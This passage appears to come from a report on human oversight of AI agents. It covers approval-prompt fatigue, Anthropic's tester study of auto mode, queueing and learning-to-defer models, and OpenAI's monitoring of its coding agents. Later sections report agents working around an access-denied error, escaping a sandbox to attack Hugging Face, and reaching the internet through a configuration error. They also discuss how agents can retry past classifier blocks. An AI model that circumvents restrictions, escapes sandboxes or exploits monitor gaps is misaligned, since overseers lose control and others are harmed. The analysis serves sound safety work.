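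The same records could provide little evidence about drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left hardly any room for acceptance to fall.

A survey could record low alert fatigue in hospitals where nobody reads the alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some participants reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Participants also described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. A developer is in a similar position when an agent stops to ask a question.

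Analysts in security operations centres, who watch for attacks on an organisation's computers, have a similar complaint. Those studied in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) attributed many false positives to correct detections of harmless activity, such as a scan that a colleague was allowed to run. As with agent monitors, a more sensitive detector won't remove such alarms if it has no information about what is permitted.

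Alahmadi and colleagues also link the burden of checking alarms to burnout among analysts. Their study is qualitative, so it explains why analysts lose patience with alarms but does not measure how many attacks they miss as a result.

### How developers respond to approval prompts

A developer who approves an agent's command is like a doctor who overrides a warning, since both go ahead. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%.

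The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, 13 times the rate for single commands. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, while the user is thinking about what they want. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the higher rate is evidence that they are willing to say no but doesn't establish that they would notice a danger in a plan.

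Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic says the share of command-line users with rules approving shell commands in advance was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The study included only cases where something had gone wrong, so it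 can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval ends badly.

Uninformative prompts are a separate problem from fatigue. Even a fully attentive developer who sees only a script's name can't tell whether the script is safe.

Being careful in general doesn't seem to help much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

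Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs, the lists of lines changed in each file, were more careful with several of the riskiest types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

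Developers who knew about the risks tended to be less careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because developers who approve freely run into more incidents. Either way, warning developers about careless approval is unlikely to be enough to make them review more closely.

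The survey also suggests that supervision is tiring even when agents save work. About 83% of the developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. These figures are self-reported by volunteers recruited mostly through LinkedIn and a survey website, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

A 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because nearly all the commands are safe. In the million-call example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of the calls and a reviewer who never read anything would approve 100%, so the approval rate can't distinguish them.

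By this standard, a 97% approval rate is rather low. If reviewers refused 3% of a million calls, they would refuse 30,000 to stop at most 100 dangerous ones. The real imbalance is smaller because the calls that trigger prompts are riskier than average, but most refusals probably have nothing to do with danger, since the user may just want the agent to try something else.

Approvals are not proof of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that learned from those approvals could start automatically approving similar commands, even if the user had only been clicking out of habit while tired.

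Better evidence would compare how often people refuse commands known to be dangerous with how often they refuse harmless ones. If people approve 97% of commands because 97% are safe, they should still refuse nearly every dangerous one. It would also help to know how long they looked at each prompt and whether they could say afterwards what the command does.

### One dangerous command in a routine session

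For its August 2026 study, Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

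The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Anthropic also ran auto mode's classifier, the staged monitor described earlier, on the same 1,053 commands. The testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the tester alone blocked 6, which leaves 137 that both blocked and 110 that neither did.

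| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the testers runs from about 12% to 16%. A careful reviewer would have refused most of these commands, so the result is also strong evidence against the idea that people approve 97% of prompts because they have correctly judged them safe, at least for people like these testers.

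The table also shows that the testers were a poor backup for the classifier. They blocked about 15% of the commands it caught but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have meant asking people about every command.

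Anthropic reports that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation or a loss of vigilance, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people and can't show whether any one person's performance declined.

Those groups may have differed from the start. Testers who read every prompt get through fewer in an hour than those who click immediately, so the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the least careful to begin with. They may also have had longer or duller tasks. The vendor could have ruled this out only by randomly assigning how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one, and then accounting for anyone who stopped early. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did this, or how many testers were in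 each group.

Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain few of the misses. If every tester had blocked commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and about 874 of the 910 misses would remain. Most testers who approved the dangerous command would probably have approved it at the start of the session too.

Most of the failure must therefore have other causes. The testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, or they may not have understood the command. Dangerous prompts were also very rare in these sessions, and rarity alone makes people more likely to miss them.

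The testers may also have cared less about dangerous commands because the code was in a test environment and not their own. That would make them look worse than real users, while knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them look better. The study can't show which effect was stronger, so 13.6% is an uncertain guide to how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

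The comparison also leaves out false positives. Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode wrongly blocked ordinary calls in this test, or how often the testers refused harmless prompts. An earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls, and people refuse 3% of all prompts in ordinary use. If the testers also refused 3% of typical prompts, they were only four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a typical one.

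Anthropic sells the product, designed the test and chose dangerous commands that were meant to be obvious. The classifier may lose much of its lead when the danger depends on what the user meant. In Ji and colleagues' test with ambiguous requests, it missed 70% of the dangerous actions it checked. A user who knows which job or branch they had in mind could do much better, but this is a guess because the test didn't include people.

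In a weblog post about the announcement, Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Both points seem fair. The study gives good reason to believe that the classifier does better than a person who clicks through prompts, but it did not test anyone who had been told to look for dangerous commands and given time to do so.

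Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A language model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

Unlike the tester study, this evidence comes from people's own work, but the two groups may not be comparable. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the pipeline flagged. If it flagged many harmless auto mode sessions, for instance because they contained a blocked action, the 2.4% would make auto mode look safer than it is. The share of all sessions that ended in serious harm would be more informative,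 but Anthropic doesn't report it.

### Fewer and clearer prompts

People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

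The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each prompt. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. They were clearly distinguishing between the two kinds of action, but they still let through two-fifths of the overreach.

This result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. In Yan's study, 39% of the actions were overreach, so participants had frequent reminders that refusing was sometimes right. The prompts explained each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and the participants had no other work to do. Any of these differences could have helped participants detect overreach. The study does show that asking people for approval doesn't always lead to low detection.

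People were also more likely to block an action when they could see a reason to object. 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, but 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Many participants may have seen the call as helpful, but Yan counted it as overreach, so some of the "misses" may be disagreements about what an assistant should do.

Seeing fewer prompts didn't necessarily make people more careful. Another group of 35 people first chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask or never act in each of four categories, such as spending money. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were shown, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt.

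Part of this difference may be a selection effect, because people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it and so could not refuse any. But the group that set rules also blocked less overreach in total, by about 20 percentage points after statistical adjustment, even though that total includes everything their rules stopped. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves.

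### Changes over months

People may work with the same agents for years, while a session lasts hours at most. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of pull requests (PRs) that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten PRs over about seven months.

Reviewers approved 30.1% of pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. The rise was larger between the first and last tenths of their reviews, from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest.

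Yu and colleagues considered whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, but that seems unlikely because approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell during the period. The agents' pull requests weren't getting smaller either. The remaining explanations are that reviewers had stopped looking closely or that they had good reason to trust the agents more.

The study favours habituation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments. It argues that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line of better code will find fewer faults, write fewer comments and approve more often. Developers updated all four main agents during 2025, and the study did not directly measure whether the code improved.

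The time reviewers took is just as ambiguous. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The pull requests were probably waiting in a longer queue, since reviewers were hardly studying the code for all that time. A longer queue would fit overload at least as well as habituation.

Researchers could separate justified trust from habituation by putting equally faulty pull requests into the same reviewers' queues at random points, some early and some months later. If the reviewers caught as many faults late as early, their extra approvals would be justified. If they caught fewer, they would be reviewing less closely, even if the agents' code had improved.

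## Choosing which alerts reach a person

Reviewers have a fixed amount of attention, and each case a monitor sends them uses some of it. Before escalating a case, an operator should therefore consider how dangerous it looks, whether a reviewer will be able to tell if it is dangerous, how long the review will take, and what happens to the other cases in the meantime.

### Waiting times in a queue

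If a alerts arrive per hour and each takes s minutes to review, a single reviewer is busy for this share of the time:

u = a × s / 60

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each alert can clear 20 an hour. If 25 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by five an hour. After a six-hour shift, 30 alerts remain, which would take another hour and a half to clear.

Long delays begin well before the reviewer reaches full capacity. Alerts arrive unevenly, and a reviewer can't use a quiet ten minutes to work on alerts that don't exist yet. Each burst leaves a backlog that only spare time can clear, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has very little of it. In the simplest standard model of a queue, alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average. The average wait before a review starts is then:

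wait = s × u / (1 − u)

| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |

Going from 18 to 19 alerts an hour adds about 6% to the work and more than doubles the average wait. These are long-run averages that assume the backlog carries over from one shift to the next. If the reviewer starts each morning with an empty queue, waits will be shorter when alerts arrive almost as fast as the reviewer can handle them. But false alarms from agents tend to cluster, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts.

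Alerts wait much less time when reviewers share a queue. If two reviewers each get 18 alerts an hour in separate queues, an alert waits 27 minutes on average. If they draw from one queue instead, the average wait falls to about 13 minutes, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog.

A slow response to an approval prompt holds up the agent, while a slow response to an alert about a finished action may let the agent go on doing damage. In both cases, an alert budget that fills every minute of the reviewers' day is too high.

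### When more escalation catches less

Waiting is one cost of a long queue, and tired reviewers are another. Turan models a reviewer whose chance of recognising a dangerous case depends on ℓ, the number of cases they have reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before they tire, and r_min is their lowest possible reliability. With C = 50 and r_min = 0.2, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 90th, where it stays.

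Suppose one policy escalates 30 cases in a day, 7 of them dangerous. The reviewer stays fresh and catches all 7. A more cautious policy escalates 200 cases, including 9 dangerous ones spread evenly through the day. The reviewer's average reliability over 200 reviews is about 48%, so they catch about 4.3 of the 9. The reviewer therefore catches almost three fewer dangerous cases under the more cautious policy, even though it escalates two more.

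This result depends on the order of the cases. If the reviewer worked through the 30 cases from the first policy and then the other 170, they would catch the same 7 and, on average, 0.8 of the remaining 2, so the extra cases would help a little. Analysts can sort a queue this way, but a user answering approval prompts has to take them in the order the agent acts. Over-escalation is therefore a more serious problem for approval prompts than for analysts' queues.

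Turan applied the model to the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier, varying the threshold to change how many reached the reviewer. The table shows the best escalation rate for three values of C, and the share of dangerous actions that got past both the monitor and the reviewer.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
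|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in all three cases. But even for a reviewer who began to tire after 10 reviews, the best policy escalated about 80 of the 125 actions (64%). This was because two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, and an exhausted reviewer in this model still catches a fifth of what they see, which is better than letting the actions run. The results therefore don't support stopping escalation once reviewers reach capacity. In ordinary traffic, where nearly all actions are harmless, the best escalation rate would probably be far lower.

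Turan assumed the fatigue in this study by choosing the shape of the decline and simulating the reviewer, and the paper describes the outcome as a modelling result. If reliability falls steeply enough with load, a policy that escalates only some alerts can perform best. The reviewer's assumed starting reliability is also generous, since the testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

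The labels are also debatable. Turan alone decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous. When language models played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic one called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The mechanism is plausible, but the percentages in the table can't be used to estimate what a real team would miss.

An attacker can also exploit an overloaded reviewer, which is a further reason to keep routine cases out of the queue.

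### Learning to defer

Turan's policy escalates whatever looks risky enough. Another approach is to escalate a case if the person would decide it better than the machine. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls this learning to defer.

They were extending an older method, rejection learning, in which a model passes on any case where it lacks confidence. Each pass carries a fixed penalty, as if the person who takes over were equally good at everything. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with the person's own error:

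loss = (1 − d) × (model's error) + d × (person's error)

Here d is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model decides. The loss is lowest when the system defers exactly the cases where the person's expected error is smaller than the model's. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if the person's error is the same on every case.

Their example is a model that detects skin cancer and is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

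The same reasoning applies to agents. A monitor that is unsure whether the user consented to an action should ask the user. But if the prompt would show the user only a script's file name, a model that can read the script should assess it instead, even if that model is far from perfect.

Simple versions of learning to defer ignore workload. If one analyst is better than the model and all their colleagues at everything, the method sends that analyst every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeCCaF, a method that limits how many cases each person receives. Most of the research team works at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

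DeCCaF uses a classifier to estimate the chance that a case is fraudulent, and a second model to estimate each analyst's chance of judging that case correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimize the expected cost of errors without giving any analyst more cases than their limit. The operator can change the limits every day, for instance when an analyst is away. Training requires only one analyst's decision per past case, which is usually all a company has.

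Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these among nine simulated analysts and the classifier. Only about 11% of the flagged applications were fraudulent at the stricter alert setting and 6% at the looser one, so the task is more like an agent monitor's queue than most tests of learning to defer are.

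On average, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. It clearly beat another learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. It reduced the cost of errors by about 1% to 19% compared with assigning alerts at random. In the scenario with the 1% reduction, DeCCaF could not reliably predict which analysts would be right. That may explain the small reduction, although its predictions were also unreliable in another scenario where it reduced the cost by 15%.

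Routing cases by skill can be unfair to the best analysts. If they get all the hardest cases, their error rates rise and they may look worse than others. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides fresh data for retraining.

DeCCaF assumes that an analyst is as accurate on the last case of the day as on the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases the person has already handled in the session. The simulated person's accuracy rises slightly during a warm-up period, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum.

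FALCON uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards correct final decisions. The operator sets limits on the share of cases that go to the person. Each case sent to the person makes them less reliable later, so FALCON can learn to reserve the person for cases where they will help most.

Zhang and colleagues used four sets of images: everyday objects, slides of colon tissue, microscope pictures of bone, and photographs sorted by emotion. They measured accuracy averaged over every possible division of work, from all human to all AI. FALCON beat the best of four rivals by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. On the everyday objects, they also trained each method on the fatigue pattern it would face. FALCON's lead was then 0.8 points when the reviewer barely tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. This is what one would expect if the gain comes from taking fatigue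 into account.

But no human reviewers took part. For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues simulated a reviewer whose recall declined as radiologists' did in a 1997 study of mammogram reading, from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON did best in that test too. The simulated reviewers still made mistakes at random, regardless of the image's difficulty, and every case tired them equally. Judging images accurately is also quite different from finding one dangerous action among thousands of harmless ones.

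FALCON and DeCCaF are promising designs, but they still need a trial with real reviewers of agents. Meanwhile, an operator can use the basic ideas without the software by counting the cases each reviewer has handled and requiring a stronger reason to send that reviewer each additional one.

### What a minute of review is worth

A simple rule combines these considerations. For each case, let p be the probability that it is dangerous and q the chance that the reviewer would recognise the danger. Let L be the loss that a correct decision could still avert, and t the number of minutes the review takes. Leaving aside the harm from wrongly stopping harmless work, each minute of review averts an expected loss of:

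v = p × q × L / t

Reviewers should take the cases with the highest v first and stop when their time runs out. To see why, suppose they are about to spend a minute on a case worth $40 a minute while a case worth $200 a minute goes unread. Moving that minute to the second case averts another $160. Swaps like this keep improving the result until no unread case is worth more per minute than any case the reviewers have chosen. (The rule can be slightly off at the end of a shift, when the next case on the list is too long for the time that remains.)

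The following alerts and their figures are invented.

| Alert | p | q | L | t | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a table in a live database, not yet run | 5% | 80% | $50,000 | 10 min | $200 |
| Cancelling a job that may belong to a colleague | 40% | 90% | $500 | 3 min | $60 |
| Upload of customer data, already finished | 90% | 95% | $1,000 | 15 min | $57 |
| Running a script, shown only by its file name | 20% | 10% | $20,000 | 10 min | $40 |

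A reviewer with 15 minutes who starts with the alert most likely to be a real danger would use all of them on the upload and avert an expected $855 in damage. Reviewing the deletion and the job instead would take 13 minutes and avert an expected $2,180. The upload is almost certainly a real leak, but most of its damage has already happened.

The script ranks last because the reviewer can't judge it from its name. If the alert showed what the script does and q rose to 80%, reviewing it would be worth $320 a minute and it would move to the top. Better information in an alert can therefore be worth more than extra review time.

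When q, L and t are the same for every case, ranking by v gives the same order as ranking by probability, which is how the budget rule ranks cases. To account for wrong refusals, the operator subtracts the expected loss they cause from p × q × L before dividing by t.

Fatigue adds a cost that v does not include. With the values used above for Turan's model, adding one case at the front of a queue of 90 or more moves every later case back one place and lowers the reviewer's reliability on those cases by a total of 0.8, equivalent to losing most of one perfect review. If 5% of the later cases are dangerous and missing each one would cost $10,000, the extra case adds $400 in expected losses, in addition to the reviewer's time. An operator who escalates routine cases as a precaution may incur this cost many times a day. Turan suggests a policy that weighs the expected benefit of a review against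 the reviewer's remaining attention, but leaves it to future work.

The rule's weakness is that somebody has to guess the numbers, especially L. Rough guesses are often good enough, because the values in a real queue can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. They don't work for very rare catastrophes, where the result is a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss and both are guesses. An operator should require a person's approval for every action that could cause such a catastrophe.

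### Tiers, duplicates and plans

Few operators will calculate v for every alert. Sorting alerts into a few severity tiers gives a rough version of the same ranking and can greatly shorten the wait for the worst cases. If 2 of the 19 alerts our example reviewer receives each hour are severe, and the reviewer always takes a severe alert next, the average wait for those alerts falls from 57 minutes to about 3. The average wait for the others rises only slightly, to about 63 minutes.

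Severity labels help only if the top tier stays small. If the monitor labels 17 of the 19 alerts severe, those 17 wait about 19 minutes, and the truly urgent ones are mixed in with the rest. The label should also reflect how much a quick response would help, because an irreversible action that has already finished may be less urgent than a smaller problem that is still spreading.

Grouping duplicates saves time when one cause produces many alerts. Suppose a harmless script with an alarming name sets off 40 alerts in a week. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes two hours, and by the end the reviewer is probably closing them unread. A grouped alert that lists all 40 runs might take five minutes to review.

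When a reviewer makes one decision about 40 grouped alerts, it also covers any that differ in an important way. Grouping alerts only because they triggered the same rule could hide a deletion of live data among 39 deletions of temporary files. Grouping is safer when the command, target and user all match and the reviewer can see any remaining differences. The dismissal of a group should also expire, since a script can change while its name stays the same.

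Operators can also reduce the number of prompts by asking people to approve a plan instead of each command. A developer who sees "delete these six branches from the shared server", followed by the branch names, can make one informed decision. The monitor then compares each command with the approved plan, and the system asks again only if the agent departs from it. Judging by the rejection rates in Claude Code, people are also more willing to object to a plan than to a single command, though often for reasons unrelated to safety.

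A vaguely worded plan is a weak safeguard. Approving "clean up the repository" allows almost anything, much like a rule that permits every shell command. Agents also discover things while working that no plan could list, such as a branch that turns out to contain a colleague's unfinished work. For an irreversible step, the plan should name the exact target, and a new target should require a new approval.

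### Returning a block to the agent

The easiest way to handle many alerts is to send them back to the agent, as auto mode does with most of its blocks. Anthropic points out that a false positive then usually leads to one retry, instead of an approval prompt that takes a person's attention.

In the million-call example, if the monitor blocked flagged calls automatically instead of sending them to reviewers, each day's false alerts would lead to about 4,000 retries instead of about 200 hours of review. This is the main reason a false positive rate of 0.4% can be acceptable for automatic blocking but far too high for a queue that people have to read.

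An agent that retries after a block may settle for a worse solution, and the user may never learn that a mistaken block was the cause. When the only open question is whether the user consents, there is no safer approach to try, and the agent should stop and ask.

An agent that is trying to do something dangerous also gets another chance with each retry. Auto mode's fallback rule, which calls a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, limits these chances but doesn't remove them. If the classifier misses each dangerous attempt with a probability of 17%, the miss rate in Anthropic's first test, and the misses are independent, it has a 57% chance (0.83³) of blocking the first three attempts. That leaves a 43% chance that at least one gets through before the system calls anyone. If the classifier instead makes the same judgement every time, the chance stays at 17%. The actual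 figure is probably between the two, since the attempts would be similar but not identical.

The limit of twenty covers blocks spread over a long session. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would need about 5,000 checked calls, on average, to reach it through false positives alone. A person should look at any session that reaches it much sooner, because either the agent keeps trying actions it isn't allowed to take or the classifier often blocks harmless calls in that project.

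An operator should also log the blocks that never reach a person. One such block means little, but an analyst would want to know if the same agent keeps proposing to switch off a security check in different sessions.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

A monitor that reads sessions after they end can't block an action, so people need to follow up on what it finds. OpenAI runs such a monitor on the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported on the company's account of it in March 2026.

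At that time, the monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. It read each session in full, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its tool calls, within 30 minutes of the session ending. It then assigned a category and a severity level, and staff saw only the sessions that looked problematic. This saved staff time and limited how many of their colleagues' conversations they had to read.

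Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 were rated moderate severity and went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent scheming coherently against its developers.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for reviewers to examine each one properly. If "tens of millions" of trajectories means at least 20 million, the monitor sent people no more than one in 20,000. But many of the alerts came from tests in which staff deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Tarre gives no figure for how many of the rest were real, so the monitor's precision on ordinary work is unknown.

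OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure with confidence how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in real, open-ended work. The small number of alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehave, that the monitor misses much of their misbehaviour, or some of both. OpenAI said the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had. This is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy because it includes only misbehaviour obvious enough for an employee to notice.

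The monitor also caught every attempt in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI cautioned that the test was in several ways easier than real use. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mostly in unusual or local set-ups. For scale, 0.1% of 20 million trajectories is 20,000, which is 20 times the number of moderate alerts.

Reviewing a single alert can reveal a problem that affects many other sessions. In one case, an agent that received an "Access is denied" error tried several ways around the restriction before it complied. The investigation found that OpenAI's instructions had encouraged this, and rewording them made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them. When operators estimate the value of a review, they should include the future alerts and incidents it may prevent.

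The March figures describe an earlier period and an earlier system, so the finding of "none at the highest severity" may not hold for OpenAI's agents today. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access to that model and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited use. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, outside evaluators also found gaps in the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed them.

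In October 2026, OpenAI described an expanded system with more automated steps before a person gets involved. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that probes screen much of the activity first, and a random 5% of what they pass still gets further review to help find cases they missed. Internal use of Codex skips the probes and goes straight to a reviewing model, which checks it after each turn rather than at the end of the session. If that model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent collects the related transcripts and reconstructs what happened.

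The investigating agent reduces t in the formula for v, because a person can judge a reconstructed sequence of events in fewer minutes. It may also raise q if the reconstruction is right. But if the agent leaves out the decisive step, the person may dismiss a real case more confidently than before.

OpenAI tested the expanded system on recorded activity from the attack on Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded the system, so this result is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar incident.

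A real incident in September offers better evidence on speed. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the open internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still under way. If each review took three minutes, a single reviewer who was busy 95% of the time would have taken almost an hour, on average, to get to the alert.

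## Errors that change from one run to the next

Ordinary software faults are reproducible. If a program miscalculates the tax of customers born on 29 February, it makes the same mistake every time someone enters that date. A developer can trace the cause, fix it and add a test that fails if the fault returns. A few software faults are intermittent, usually because they depend on timing, and these are much harder to fix.

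An unstable error is one that a generative system makes on only some runs of a task, or in a different form each time. Such errors are common in language models. For example, an agent given the same cleanup task twenty times may succeed on nineteen runs and delete a colleague's branch on the other, or it may delete a different wrong branch on each of several runs. Monitors that are language models make unstable errors too.

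### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a score z, and software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The system then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and at a temperature of 1 they have chances of 90% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, so the more likely token has a 98.8% chance. At zero, the system always picks the token with the highest score.

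An agent's session involves thousands of these choices, and each one becomes part of the model's input for the next. Jarmak describes a 2026 study in which Bjarnason and colleagues examined 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Runs began to diverge within the first few percent of the generated text. The share of problems solved in a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

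In the same study, the standard deviation between runs stayed above 1.5 points even with the temperature set to zero, which should remove all of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

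A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest order for the additions depends on the size of the batch. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is.

The lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 runs. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to arithmetic routines whose order of additions doesn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

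Rounding differences are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when the top two scores are close, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities across several models and types of processor. The effect was significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. If a monitor answers yes or no, any changes in its answers between runs should therefore occur mainly in borderline cases.

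Operators can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows processing. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that took 26 seconds with ordinary software took 42 seconds with the lab's better deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for a later version. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may be why people use deterministic processing mainly for debugging and verification, and seldom for live services.

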